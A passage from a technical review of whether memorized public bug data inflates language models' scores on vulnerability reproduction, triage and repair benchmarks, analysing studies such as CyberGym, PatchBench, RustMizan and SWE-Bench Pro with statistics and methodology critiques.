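Here p₁ and n₁ are the success rate and number of older bugs, and p₂ and n₂ are the same for the newer ones. The second term under the root is almost six times as large as the first, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 142 newer bugs. Adding thousands of old bugs would hardly narrow the interval. (A simple interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side runs from 0.0 to 8.2 points. Newcombe's method, which is more accurate when there are so few successes, gives −1.2 to +7.3.)

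GPT-4.1 reproduced eight of the 142 newer bugs. The gap between its success rates on older and newer bugs would have been statistically significant only if it had reproduced six or fewer. If half of its successes on older bugs came from memory, its true success rate on new bugs would be 4.9%, and it would reproduce six or fewer of the 142 only about 46% of the time. The comparison would therefore probably have missed an effect of that size.

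The test would have a 90% chance of producing a significant result only if the true success rate on new bugs were about 2.7% or lower, at least 7 points below the rate on older bugs. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that memory made no difference, and rules out only the possibility that these models owed nearly all their successes to memory.

### Do low success rates rule out memory?

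Wang and colleagues also argued that public pages don't show how to trigger a bug, and they thought the low success rates of every model supported this. Low rates do limit how many bugs a model could have solved from memory, since a model that solved 10% of the bugs can't have solved more than 10% that way. But any share of those successes could still have come from memory.

The argument also fails once scores rise. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, tested Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 on all 1,507 tasks, and it passed 1,286 (85.3%). The best result Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 was 22.0%, for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort on a random subset of 300 tasks. The test conditions differed greatly, because GLM-5.3 ran in Claude Code at maximum reasoning effort with up to four hours per task.

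GLM-5.3 may have scored 85.3% because it is much better at analysis, not because it memorized the bugs. In that case memorization would add little, as the score model in an earlier section suggests. But nobody can now cite low scores as evidence that memorization is unimportant. The benchmark's data have also been online since 2025, so a newer model may have been trained on the tasks themselves as well as the bugs behind them.

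Wang and colleagues' comparison may also have understated how much GPT-5 remembered. They tested it with minimal reasoning, and it scored 7.7%. High reasoning effort nearly tripled that score on the smaller subset. An agent that remembers where a fault is must still build an input that reaches it, and a model that does little reasoning may fail at that step.

GLM-5.3's results on older and newer tasks are hard to interpret. It passed 84.6% of the 1,368 tasks from ARVO and 92.1% of the 139 more recent ones. Judging by the counts, those 139 are nearly the same bugs as the 142 after GPT-4.1's cutoff. GPT-4.1, which could not have seen the newer bugs, did worse on them than on the older ones, while GLM-5.3 did better. Memory could explain this difference if GLM-5.3 had trained on the newer bugs. However, GLM-5.3 could have seen the older bugs too, and o4-mini, tested on the same 142 newer bugs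 as GPT-4.1, did no worse on them than on the older ones. The newer tasks may instead suit a stronger agent or contain fewer mistakes.

### How accurate are CyberGym's tasks and pass marks?

Measuring a gap of a few points requires accurate scoring. CyberGym compares two versions of a program, and Ding and Wu point out that developers may have fixed several bugs between them, so an input that crashes only the older version may have triggered the wrong bug.

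They checked this in two steps. First, they compared each task's description, fix and program versions with the original crash report, which they treated as the definition of the bug. A language model labeled every task twice, and experts settled the 107 tasks on which the two labels differed. After a blind human review of 90 tasks on which the labels agreed, they changed the labels of two. The final count was 338 inconsistent tasks, or 22.4%.

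They then checked which bug each of GLM-5.3's passing inputs had triggered. An input counted as correct if the error type and the first three project functions on the crash stack matched the original report. Otherwise, a language model compared the two crashes using the source code. Of the 1,286 inputs that passed, 89 triggered a different bug and 10 gave too little evidence to tell. Counting those 99 as failures lowers the score from 85.3% to 78.8%.

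| Problem with the task | Tasks | GLM-5.3 passed | Passed with the intended bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| None found | 1,169 | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| The "repaired" version still has a fault that fits the description | 205 | 71.7% | 61.5% |
| The description and fix both concern another bug | 110 | 63.6% | 34.5% |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 64.3% | 42.9% |
| Only the fix is unrelated | 9 | 88.9% | 88.9% |
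| All tasks | 1,507 | 85.3% | 78.8% |

One of the wrong passes was on a task for HarfBuzz, a library that arranges characters in a font for display. The intended bug was in code that reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input contained no such table and crashed a different part of the program. The input passed because the repaired version also included a fix for that second bug.

The marking can also wrongly fail an input. In rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images, the developers added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but left it out of the code for green ones. GLM-5.3's input crashed the old version in the right place, but it was marked as a failure because it also crashed the repaired version in the same function.

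Ding and Wu acknowledge that nobody has independently checked their judgments about which bug each input triggered, and they tested only one model, once. Still, the 6.6-point difference between their two scores is about as large as the smallest gap that the before-and-after comparison could reliably detect. Anyone repeating that comparison should count only inputs that trigger the intended bug, because triggering a different bug is not evidence that the model remembered the intended one.

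The 110 tasks whose descriptions concern another bug could serve as a test of memory. GLM-5.3 triggered the original bug in 38 of its 70 passes on those tasks. Memorization of the original crash may explain this, but an agent that searched the same program for any crash would also sometimes find the original bug. The pass rule also favors that bug because the repaired version usually fixes it.

### Is the dividing date right?

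The disclosure date is a poor dividing line because a bug's fix may have been public earlier. CyberGym gained about 16 bugs a month between August 2024 and April 2025. If OSS-Fuzz opened each report a month after the fix, as its older rule specified, about 16 of the 142 bugs counted as new for GPT-4.1 would have had public fixes before the cutoff. Using the date of the fix commit would avoid this problem.

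Some new bugs closely resemble old ones. Ding and Wu labeled 89 CyberGym tasks as cases where the fix left the same fault in a copied function or a neighboring branch. In OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards, the developers corrected a loop in the function that reads keys but left a faulty loop in the function that reads PINs until a later commit. If a model's training cutoff fell between two such commits, the second bug would count as new, although the model could have learned almost the whole answer from the first fix.

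Training cutoffs are also imprecise. A company may give only a month, and the corpus may include some later text. The stated date may also not cover post-training, which can include practice on OSS-Fuzz crashes, as Xiaomi's did.

All these problems put familiar bugs into the group that should contain none, which makes the measured gap too small. For example, if memory adds 6 points on old bugs but a fifth of the supposedly new bugs are just as familiar to the model, the measured gap would be only 4.8 points. Leaving out bugs fixed within several months of the cutoff would reduce this error but also shrink the sample.

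### Comparing two models with different cutoffs

Even with the right date, a gap in a model's scores between older and newer bugs could come from difficulty instead of memory. A second model can help separate these causes. Suppose model A has an earlier cutoff than model B, and a tester gives both models one group of bugs fixed between the two cutoffs and another fixed after both. Only B can remember the first group, and neither can remember the second.

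The numbers below are illustrative.

| Model | Bugs fixed between the cutoffs | Bugs fixed after both cutoffs | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (earlier cutoff) | 60% | 54% | 6 |
| B (later cutoff) | 78% | 66% | 12 |

Model A has seen neither group, so its drop of 6 points suggests that the second group is harder. Model B's drop of 12 points includes the same difference in difficulty plus the loss of memory. The estimated effect of memory is the difference between the drops:

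(78 − 66) − (60 − 54) = 6 points

A tester with only model B would have attributed all 12 points to memory. If the newer bugs are easier, the tester could instead miss the effect of memory. Suppose model B scored 72% on both groups. A before-and-after comparison would show no effect. But if model A rose from 54% to 60%, model B should have improved too, and the same calculation would again give a memory effect of 6 points.

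The method assumes that a harder group of bugs lowers both models' scores by the same amount. This is unlikely if one model already solves, say, 92% of the bugs, because it can't improve much on an easier group. The two models should therefore have fairly similar scores, and the tester should run them in the same agent with the same limits.

CyberGym's published groups almost allow a comparison of two models on bugs disclosed between their training cutoffs. All the bugs disclosed after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cutoff presumably also came after GPT-4.1's, which leaves 54 bugs that only Claude could have seen. Wang and colleagues' table does not list separate results for those 54, and at a success rate of about 10%, each model would have solved only about five. The group sizes also show that GPT-5 had an earlier cutoff than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although OpenAI released it about six months later. A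 tester could therefore find two models of similar strength with different cutoffs.

The main obstacle is again the small number of bugs. CyberGym has only 139 from its most recent nine months. For the scores in the table, a margin of error of 6 points would require about 940 bugs in each group if the two models' results were independent. Somewhat fewer would be enough in practice, because both models attempt the same bugs and tend to succeed on the same ones.

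### Two checks from 2026

*Sifting the Noise*, the study of agents that filter out false alarms from code scanners, includes three checks for contamination. Its main test set was a public collection of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of which contain a deliberate vulnerability. In the first check, the researchers gave three models only a program's label, such as "BenchmarkTest00171", and asked whether the program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 51.6% of the time, GPT-5 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat 49.8%.

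These scores are no better than guessing, since a model that answered "vulnerable" every time would also have scored 51.6%. The models evidently couldn't recall the answers from the labels alone, but a numbered label is a weak cue, and they might have recalled the answers if shown the program's code.

The second check, a search of 15,636 agent logs for phrases such as "memorized" or "I've seen this before", found no matches. This is weak evidence against memorization, because memorized information can affect a model's output without being mentioned in its logs.

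For the third check, the researchers used OSS-Fuzz bugs in five C and C++ projects: the media player mpv, the video decoder libhevc, the calendar library libical, the GPS software gpsd and the JavaScript engine quickjs. The developers fixed these bugs between January and March 2026, 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. The researchers ran the scanner CodeQL on the faulty versions, got 804 usable alerts and drew a random sample of 50. Two people labeled the sample, agreed on 43 alerts and settled the rest by discussion. They judged 22 alerts to be false alarms and 28 to be real.

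Claude Sonnet 4, running in an agent called SWE-agent, found 21 of the 22 false alarms and wrongly dismissed one real problem. Its F1 score, which combines how many false alarms it found with how often its "false alarm" verdicts were right, was 95.5%. With only 22 false alarms in the sample, its true rate of finding them could be anywhere from about 78% to 99%.

The score is good evidence that the agent can do this task without remembered answers, but probably not mainly because of the cutoff date. The dates apply to the bugs that the developers fixed, while the 50 alerts came from a scan of the whole project. Many of the alerts concern code unrelated to the fix, including unused variables, and some of that code may be years old. The answers were new because the researchers labeled the alerts themselves.

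The agent's results also suggest that it analyzed the crashes. When the researchers stopped it from opening other files, its F1 score fell to 62.5%. The same model without an agent found only 36.4% of the false alarms, even when it received all the files the agent had opened. A model that remembered the answers should have depended less on investigating.

None of this measures inflation, because there was no matching set of older C and C++ alerts to compare against. The same agent's Java results can't serve as that comparison, since they involve a different language and different kinds of alerts.

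Hu and colleagues also added new material to their tests of how models explain vulnerabilities. Their main evaluation has 851 pairs of vulnerable and repaired C and C++ functions, of which they collected 269 themselves and took the rest from two published datasets. The newly collected pairs are a clean test only if their fixes are also newer than a model's training cutoff, which can differ among the six models in the study. The main results combine the pairs from all three sources, so they don't show whether the models did better on the published ones.

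Pairs like these could make a comparison of results before and after the training cutoff more informative. A model that remembers only that a function once had a vulnerability may call both versions vulnerable. In the smaller set of 64 published pairs, GPT-5.5 called both versions vulnerable in 44% of pairs and Sonnet 5 in 42%. A model that flags too much code as vulnerable would make the same mistake, but should do so about as often on new pairs as on old ones. If the mistake were much rarer on new pairs, memory would be a more likely explanation.

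### Keeping the bugs new

A benchmark has fewer post-cutoff bugs for models with later cutoffs. CyberGym's newest bug dates from 21 April 2025. The dates in *Sifting the Noise* put Claude Sonnet 4's cutoff at around March 2025, so only a few of CyberGym's bugs can postdate it. This probably explains why Claude Sonnet 4 is missing from Wang and colleagues' before-and-after table, although it had the highest score in their main comparison. Models released in 2026 very probably have later cutoffs, and CyberGym has no post-cutoff bugs for any model with a cutoff after April 2025.

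Testers therefore need a steady supply of new bugs. OSS-Fuzz provides one, and *Sifting the Noise* took its five projects from the latest OSS-Fuzz records in the OSV database.

Few new bugs meet CyberGym's standards. The benchmark contains about 15 bugs for each month it covers, so collecting a group of 142 takes more than nine months, and collecting the 940 in the earlier example would take about five years. Testers would get more bugs if they dropped the requirement for an informative commit message, since ARVO is about four times as large as CyberGym. Tests that start from the crash report, as triage does, could work without those messages.

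Refreshing the bugs also means that scores from different sets are not directly comparable. A rise from one year to the next could mean that models had improved or that the new bugs were easier. Testers can deal with this by running an older model on each new set, which would also supply the second model for the comparison of cutoffs. This works only until the company that sells the older model withdraws it.

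## Do injected, moved and rewritten bugs remove the advantage?

Testers who can't wait for enough new bugs can make unseen test items from existing code. They can inject a new bug into a working program, move an old bug into a newer version of its project, or rewrite the code around an old bug so that it looks different but behaves the same.

In mruby, a tester could inject a bug by breaking some unrelated condition in the compiler. To transplant the 2022 bug, the tester would change the corrected 13 back to 14 in a recent release. To rewrite it, the tester would keep the faulty version but rename `gen_assignment` and its variables. Remembering the developers' commit message would not help a model with the injected bug, but the model could still use it to explain the transplanted and rewritten ones, because their cause is the same.

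### Injecting faults by program

Fuzzing researchers built the first widely used injection tools to count how many known bugs a fuzzer finds. LAVA, which Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues published in 2016, looks for input bytes that a program reads but hardly uses. It then adds code that makes a memory access go wrong when those bytes hold a particular value. Because the location of each bug is known, a tester can tell which one an input has triggered. That would be useful for testing duplicate grouping, where the right answer is often uncertain.

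Critics said such bugs look artificial. Programmers rarely write code that fails only when four bytes equal a fixed number, and a fuzzer can be tuned to guess these numbers without getting better at finding real bugs. A language model reads the source code, so an arbitrary constant next to a memory access could reveal the bug immediately.

FixReverter, a tool from 2022, is meant to produce more realistic bugs. According to Shen and colleagues, it undoes fixes that follow three patterns of conditional check. The result looks like code whose author forgot a check, which is a common mistake. But a model that has seen many such bugs may look for the missing check. The tool also would not produce a fault like mruby's, where the check is there but uses the wrong number.

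A model that remembers the original, working function can also find an injected bug by looking for what differs. The risk is highest for famous projects, because their code is the most likely to appear many times in the training data. No published study seems to have measured how much this helps.

### The AI Cyber Challenge's hand-written bugs

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair vulnerabilities in open-source software without human help. To avoid contamination, the organisers wrote most of the bugs by hand, modelling them on past bugs. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) count 63 vulnerabilities in the final, 40 in C and 23 in Java, including a few real, previously unknown bugs found during preparation.

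*PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on a repair system, says domain experts designed the synthetic bugs to reflect real vulnerabilities. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of vulnerability detection, says the organisers put them into the projects' commit histories, so that competitors had to work out which commit introduced each one. During the rounds, the teams' systems could use the internet only to reach approved models and the resources needed to build the systems, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the paper on the winning entry, so they could not look up answers online.

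Zhang and colleagues later tested Claude Code, a general coding agent, on these bugs, giving it the crashing input, sanitizer report and crash stack for each one. The model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training cutoff of October 2024 came before the final. In up to three runs per bug, it correctly repaired 33 of the 63. Another 20 of its patches passed every automatic check, but experts judged them wrong.

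The 33 correct repairs are good evidence that the model can fix bugs it has never read about. They don't show how much remembering a bug would have helped, because nobody ran the same agent on the old bugs that inspired the new ones.

Some of the bugs also followed familiar patterns. Zhang and colleagues describe many of those the agents repaired as textbook cases with standard fixes, such as a boundary check or a null check. Three were backdoors marked with the word "flag", as in hacking contests, which the agent only had to delete. In shadowsocks, a tool for getting around internet censorship, the organisers had repeated one mistake at five places in a single function that parses JSON data. Three teams repaired bugs there without a crashing input for them, because some of their systems recognised the pattern and fixed every instance.

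Those five bugs were a better test of grouping duplicates. Their crashes differed only by line number, so tools that compared function names treated them as one bug. The organisers wrote in their notes that they meant shadowsocks to test patching and deduplication. Hand-written bugs have an advantage here because the person who wrote them knows the right grouping.

The final also tested another triage skill, judging whether alerts from code scanners described real vulnerabilities. The organisers sent the teams 13 alerts, 8 of them real. Among the teams that judged all the alerts, the best got 10 right, while a system that always answered "real" would have got 8. Thirteen alerts are too few to show much about whether the systems could judge them.

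### How PatchBench moves and rewrites old bugs

Writing bugs by hand takes a lot of work, so Shen and colleagues built PatchBench from bugs in ARVO. It has 213 repair tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They made each task in these steps.

1. **Choose bugs whose fix is far from the crash.** They kept a bug only if the functions that the developers repaired were missing from the crash stack. They also compared the crash stack with the call stack at the moment when the program first reached the repaired code. If more than half of all the functions in the two lists appeared in both, they rejected the bug. For example, lists of five and six functions with three in common contain eight different functions, and 3/8 is low enough to pass.
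2. **Reverse the fix.** Undoing the developers' change gives a small edit that puts the bug back.
3. **Find the newest version that accepts it.** Software tries to apply the reversed fix to later commits, looking for the one place where the surrounding lines match. If it finds none, it requires fewer matching lines and tries again. A commit counts only if the program compiles, the old PoC triggers the same sanitizer error and the developers' fix stops the crash. If a commit works, the search continues among newer ones, and otherwise among older ones.
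4. **Rewrite the code around the bug.** A tool called NatGen renames variables, changes the form of loops, swaps blocks of code and the two sides of expressions, and adds confusing but harmless code. *CodeMorph* (2025), a system that restructures code with a language model, supplies one further random change for each part of the fix, such as moving a condition into a new function. The researchers repaired any rewrite that broke the program.
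5. **Write a reference fix.** They checked what the developers' change really repaired and removed anything unrelated to the bug. If the change missed the root cause, they dropped the task. In the graphics library Skia, for example, the change that ARVO listed as the fix only altered how the test program read its input.
6. **Keep tasks that they can check thoroughly.** Each needed a working fuzzer and a set of unit tests, the small tests that developers write for individual parts of a program.

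After step 4, an agent can no longer paste in the old fix unchanged, but it can still use the idea behind the fix if it remembers it.

Step 3 guarantees that the old PoC still works, and that PoC may be on a public issue page. A transplanted bug would therefore be a poor item for a test like CyberGym's, where the agent has to produce a crashing input. It is also a problem for triage tests, because the transplanted bug has the same root cause as the original, and an explanation of the original still applies when the variable names change.

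The model may also recognize the crash report. Shen and colleagues rewrite only the code near the fix, and step 1 ensures that this code is outside the functions on the crash stack. The names on the stack should therefore match those in the public report, unless the project has since renamed them. Chen and colleagues' renaming experiment suggests that such names help a model recall a bug.

Rewriting the code might help an agent find the bug. If one function has strange variable names and pointless extra code while the rest of the project looks normal, an agent could suspect it without understanding the crash. Testers could avoid this by rewriting many unrelated functions in the same way. Shen and colleagues do not report whether agents noticed the difference.

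### Why did scores fall from 97% to 59%?

Moving and rewriting the bugs made no visible difference to how often Codex running on GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the supplied PoC from crashing the program. It did so in 97.3% of tasks on SEC-bench, where the bugs are in their original places, and in 97.2% on PatchBench, where they have been moved and rewritten.

This is weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. The two benchmarks contain different bugs, and at their sizes the difference between the scores has a margin of error of about 3 points. Both scores are also close to 100%, so memory could raise them only slightly. More importantly, an agent can usually pass by adding a check at the crash site, so the scores would probably stay high even if agents relied on memory for harder questions.

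PatchBench counts a task as solved only if the patch also passes stricter checks. Fuzzers run for 20 minutes per bug to find related inputs that crash the faulty program but not the one with the reference fix. The agent's patch must prevent all of these crashes. On harmless inputs, the patched program must give the same output as the reference version without new sanitizer errors. It must also pass the project's unit tests.

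| Agent and model | Stops the supplied PoC | Stops related crashes | Preserves behaviour | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| Atlantis, two models | 92.0% | 70.9% | 66.7% | 48.4% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

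Codex produced 207 patches that stopped the supplied PoC (97%). Of these, 174 stopped every related crash and 126 passed every check (59%). The drop from 97% to 59% comes entirely from checking the same patches more carefully, so it doesn't show the effect of removing memory. There was a similar gap on the hand-written bugs of the AI Cyber Challenge, where experts rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed automatic checks.

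One of the failures was in nDPI, a library that identifies types of network traffic. An agent called Buttercup stopped an overflow from crashing the program by deleting the whole block of code that extracts information from encrypted connections, so the program lost that feature. Some bad repairs also pass PatchBench's checks. In a manual review, Shen and colleagues found that 7.1% of the Codex patches that passed still left part of the root cause unfixed.

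The choice of bugs probably made PatchBench harder as well. *CRSBench Results*, from the industry foundation for open-source security OpenSSF, gives repair rates for three coding agents on a different set of 304 vulnerabilities. The agents succeeded in 81% of attempts when the top line of the crash stack did not match the repaired code, and in 85% to 90% when the line, function or file matched. PatchBench's rule is stricter because it excludes bugs whose repaired functions appear anywhere on the stack.

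When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task, Codex's solve rate rose only from 59.2% to 61.5%. At the $5 limit, 67 of the tasks were not solved by any of the 11 agents.

The missing comparison is a test of the same agents on the original versions of the same 213 bugs, with the same checks. Testers could then add a version that is only moved and one that is only rewritten, to see which change matters. Using the same bugs also makes the result more precise. If two versions of a bug led to different outcomes in 15% of cases, the margin of error on the difference in solve rates would be about 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for two separate sets of 213 bugs.

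Without this comparison, the best sign that PatchBench reduces copying is that very few patches resemble the reference fixes. But about 40% of the patches had a similarity score of zero, meaning the agents changed entirely different places from the reference fix. Some of the low similarity therefore comes from agents repairing the wrong code, which they might have done with the original bugs too.

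### The same models on original and rewritten code

*RustMizan* (2026) includes the comparison that PatchBench lacks. It is a benchmark of 42 publicly known memory-safety vulnerabilities in programs written in Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors. Its 173 test programs include vulnerable and repaired versions, some with the full project and others cut down to a file or a function. The agent gets only the code, without a crash report, and must decide whether the program is vulnerable, classify the vulnerability, and name the faulty functions and lines.

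The rewriting software first deletes all comments, because comments in a repaired version sometimes mention the vulnerability. It then applies one of three groups of changes. Neutral rewrites reformat the code, convert loops, swap the branches of conditions, add harmless helper functions, and give functions and variables meaningless names. Rust-specific rewrites make similar changes using Rust features. Misleading rewrites add comments that falsely call the code safe and give functions names such as `safe_fn_1`.

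Unlike PatchBench's method, this one needs no language model or manual repair. It uses Rust's own development tools, which can find every use of a name and change them all together. Before reformatting the code or inserting anything, the software marks every vulnerable line with a temporary comment so that the answer key still gives the correct locations. The method would probably be harder to apply to C, since macros (shortcuts that the compiler expands before it reads the code) can hide where a name is used.

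The table shows each model's F1 score for finding the vulnerable lines in the original code, and how many points that score rose or fell after each group of changes.

| Model | Score on original code | Change after neutral rewrites | Change after Rust-specific rewrites | Change after misleading changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.2 | −3.5 | +0.8 | −10.4 |
| GPT 5.4 | 17.5 | −1.1 | −2.0 | −3.2 |
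| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.1 | −2.4 | −0.9 | −3.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20.2 | +5.0 | −0.6 | −5.5 |

Neutral rewrites lowered the score by only 0.5 points on average, and *RustMizan* finds no overall evidence of contamination. Three of the four models did slightly worse, while Qwen gained 5 points. These changes are small for a set of this size, so memorization could still have a modest effect.

The misleading changes lowered the score by 5.6 points on average, more than a quarter of its original value. These changes test whether a false comment can fool a model. A model with no memory of the bugs could be fooled just as easily, so the drop isn't evidence of memorization.

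The models also showed little sign of remembering the bugs, even in the original code. They correctly judged whether a program was vulnerable in 56% to 65% of cases, but always answering "vulnerable" would have scored 55%, since 95 of the 173 programs are vulnerable. Remembering that a project once had a bug doesn't help much with this question, because the model must also know which version it is looking at.

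The researchers found one clear case of recall. While analysing smallvec, a library for storing short lists, Gemini gave the CVE number of a known bug, the affected version and a suspected line, none of which were in its instructions. But that number, CVE-2018-20991, is not in *RustMizan*'s list of the 42 vulnerabilities in the test. Gemini seems to have remembered a different bug in the same library, which would not have helped it find the right lines. The researchers searched only a small subset of the logs, so there may be other cases.

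### Does a lower score after rewriting prove memorization?

Some earlier studies found much larger effects than *RustMizan* did. CodeMorph's rewriting reduced a model's accuracy at completing code by 24.67% on average and by up to 45%. *RustMizan* also cites a result in which models produced up to 49% fewer correct repairs on a rewritten version of Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs.

Rewriting can make code harder to understand, which could also explain these drops, though they are often taken as evidence of contamination. CodeMorph chooses its changes with a method designed to make them more effective. This method lowers both accuracy and the code's similarity to the original. A model that had never seen the original might also struggle with the rewritten code.

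A tester can separate the effect of memory from the effect of difficulty by applying the same rewrites to code that the model can't have seen. Chen and colleagues did this with problems newer than the model, but neither *RustMizan* nor Shen and colleagues report doing so.

### What a contaminated model still recognises

*RustMizan* also tests whether rewriting the programs removes the advantage when a model has definitely seen the answers. The researchers trained three small open models on the original test programs and answers for ten full passes, then tested them on both the original and the rewritten programs.

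Training on the answers raised the F1 score for finding vulnerable lines by 47 to 72 points. Neutral and misleading rewrites removed most of this gain, and *RustMizan* concludes that rewriting effectively reduces contamination. But a model that has memorized line numbers will fail when reformatting moves the lines, even if it remembers everything else about the bug.

The scores for naming the faulty function are more relevant to crash triage, and there the rewrites did much less.

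| Model | Trained on the answers? | Original code | Neutral rewrites | Misleading changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 1.8 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 50.0 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | No | 11.7 | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Yes | 71.6 | 67.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | No | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Yes | 82.1 | 61.4 | 50.0 |

Qwen3 lost only about 4 points after neutral rewrites and stayed far ahead of the same model without the extra training. The trained Qwen2.5-Coder correctly classified every program as vulnerable or not, in both the original set and the set with misleading changes. Without that training, it was right about half the time. These models evidently recognised the programs despite the new names and layout.

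The experiment exaggerates the effect of ordinary training, where a model might see a bug only once or twice, and without an answer in the test's format. Some of the gain may come from learning that format, since the untrained models scored close to zero. Even so, the results show that rewriting can stop a model from repeating exact details while leaving it able to recognise the bug, which may be enough to answer a root-cause question.

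### Synthetic bugs also become public

Once someone publishes a synthetic bug with its answer, the bug can end up in a model's training data. Korda and Evron infer that the training data of modern models probably includes the Juliet Test Suite, an old collection of over 80,000 small programs with deliberate faults, as well as public CVE examples. Some Juliet file names also give the type of fault, as in "CWE89_SQL_Injection", so a model can answer part of the question without reading the code.

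Korda and Evron also cite research in which detection accuracy was on average 10.5% higher on synthetic sets such as Juliet than on real vulnerabilities. Memorization could account for some of the difference, but so could the file names and the simplicity of the programs.

The AI Cyber Challenge bugs are also becoming public, because the organisers are releasing the challenges as open source. OpenSSF tested newer agents on 51 vulnerabilities from the final, and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 found 47 and repaired 42. That is a much higher rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 33 correct repairs out of 63, but OpenSSF used automatic checks, including extra crashing inputs, and did not report a manual review like the one that rejected 20 of the older model's patches. Opus 4.6 is also a stronger model, and its training data may have included some of the competition's material, so the scores alone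 are not enough to tell which of these differences explains the improvement.

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that PatchBench could enter future training data and suggest applying their method to newly discovered bugs to make fresh tasks. *RustMizan* provides only the original programs and leaves testers to generate rewritten versions when they need them. The rewritten versions are therefore not public, but the originals and their answers are, and the experiment with the trained models shows how much of that knowledge can survive a rewrite. Testers could avoid the problem by injecting new faults for each round and withholding them until it ends, but they would have to keep inventing faults that look like real mistakes.

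## Are private codebases a clean test?

Software companies have bugs whose reports and fixes never left the company. A model can't have read about those bugs, so a company can use them to test triage on real faults without waiting for new public bugs or inventing faults. But private code also differs from public code in other ways, so a low score is hard to explain, and outsiders can't check the test.

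### Secret questions or secret bugs?

A private test can keep only its questions secret, or the bugs as well. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a programming benchmark from the company Scale AI, uses both approaches and divides its 1,865 problems into three parts.

| Part | Problems | Source code | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public repositories | Published |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 public repositories | Secret |
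| Commercial | 276 | 18 private repositories from startups | Secret |

Nobody can train on the held-out questions, but the developers' changes they are based on are in public repositories. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity as a field where this derivative contamination is common.

To reduce the problem, Deng and colleagues took both sets from projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They expect AI companies to avoid training on such code for legal reasons, but this is hard to verify. The licences would also protect a crash test less well, because CVE entries and articles about a bug are separate from the code.

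The commercial problems come from code that the startups never published, so neither the questions nor the fixes are public. But private programs often include copies of public libraries, and a crash in one of those may have a public fix. A model can also guess the answer to a private bug if the bug follows a common enough pattern.

### Five models on public and private Java code

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the same models on public and private vulnerabilities. The models had to find vulnerabilities in Java programs, with no crash or sanitizer report to start from. The researchers work at the Technical University of Munich and CQSE, which sells a code-quality tool called Teamscale.

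The public set, CWE-Bench-Java, has 120 projects with one known vulnerability each. The researchers dropped 20 projects for technical reasons, such as files too long for a model to read. The private set, TS-Vuls, has 35 vulnerabilities from Teamscale's own codebase, which is over ten years old and has more than 1.7 million lines. Security experts confirmed each vulnerability, and CQSE recorded them only in its internal tracker.

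For each vulnerability, the model received the full text of every file that the developers later changed to fix it. It had to list the methods (Java's functions) that needed repair, and it succeeded if at least one of them was in the real fix. Remembering the faulty method from training would have helped the model, but remembering the faulty file would not, because it already had the file. Each reported vulnerability that did not match the fix counted as a false alarm.

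In the table, recall is the share of vulnerabilities the model found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct. F1 combines the two. Each cell gives the public score, then the private one.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Statistically significant drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46% → 22% | 75% → 40% | 57% → 28% | All three |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 39% → 26% | 74% → 57% | 51% → 35% | Precision, F1 |
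| GPT-4o | 67% → 45% | 76% → 57% | 71% → 51% | Precision, recall |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65% → 43% | 42% → 26% | 51% → 32% | None |
| o3-mini | 62% → 36% | 68% → 46% | 65% → 40% | All three |

All five models did worse on the private code. Average precision fell from 56% to 34%, and average F1 fell by about 20 points. But the five results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same 35 private bugs, and unusually hard bugs would have lowered every model's scores. The margin of error is also wide because the private set is small. GPT-4o found 76 of the 100 public vulnerabilities and 20 of the 35 private ones, a gap of 19 percentage points, plus or minus about 18.

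Dozono and colleagues also divided the vulnerabilities into two types. The average F1 score fell by 27 points for access control and by about 16 for injection, where an attacker gets the program to run or display hostile text. GPT-4o did slightly better on the private injection bugs, though there were only ten of them. The researchers suggest that contamination may affect some types of vulnerability more than others.

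The two sets may contain different kinds of access-control bug. All 46 public bugs are path traversals, in which a crafted file name leads the program outside the folder it should stay in. The 25 private bugs were labeled less precisely and may include other mistakes, such as a missing permission check. Path traversal follows a familiar pattern, but spotting a missing permission check requires knowing which users should have access.

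### Splitting the public bugs by date

Dozono and colleagues then compared the 81 public vulnerabilities whose CVE records date from before 2023 to the 19 whose records date from 2023 onwards. Each model's F1 score was lower on the newer group.

| Model | Stated training cutoff | F1, before 2023 | F1, 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 74% | 56% |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 70% | 44% |
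| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 52% | 47% |
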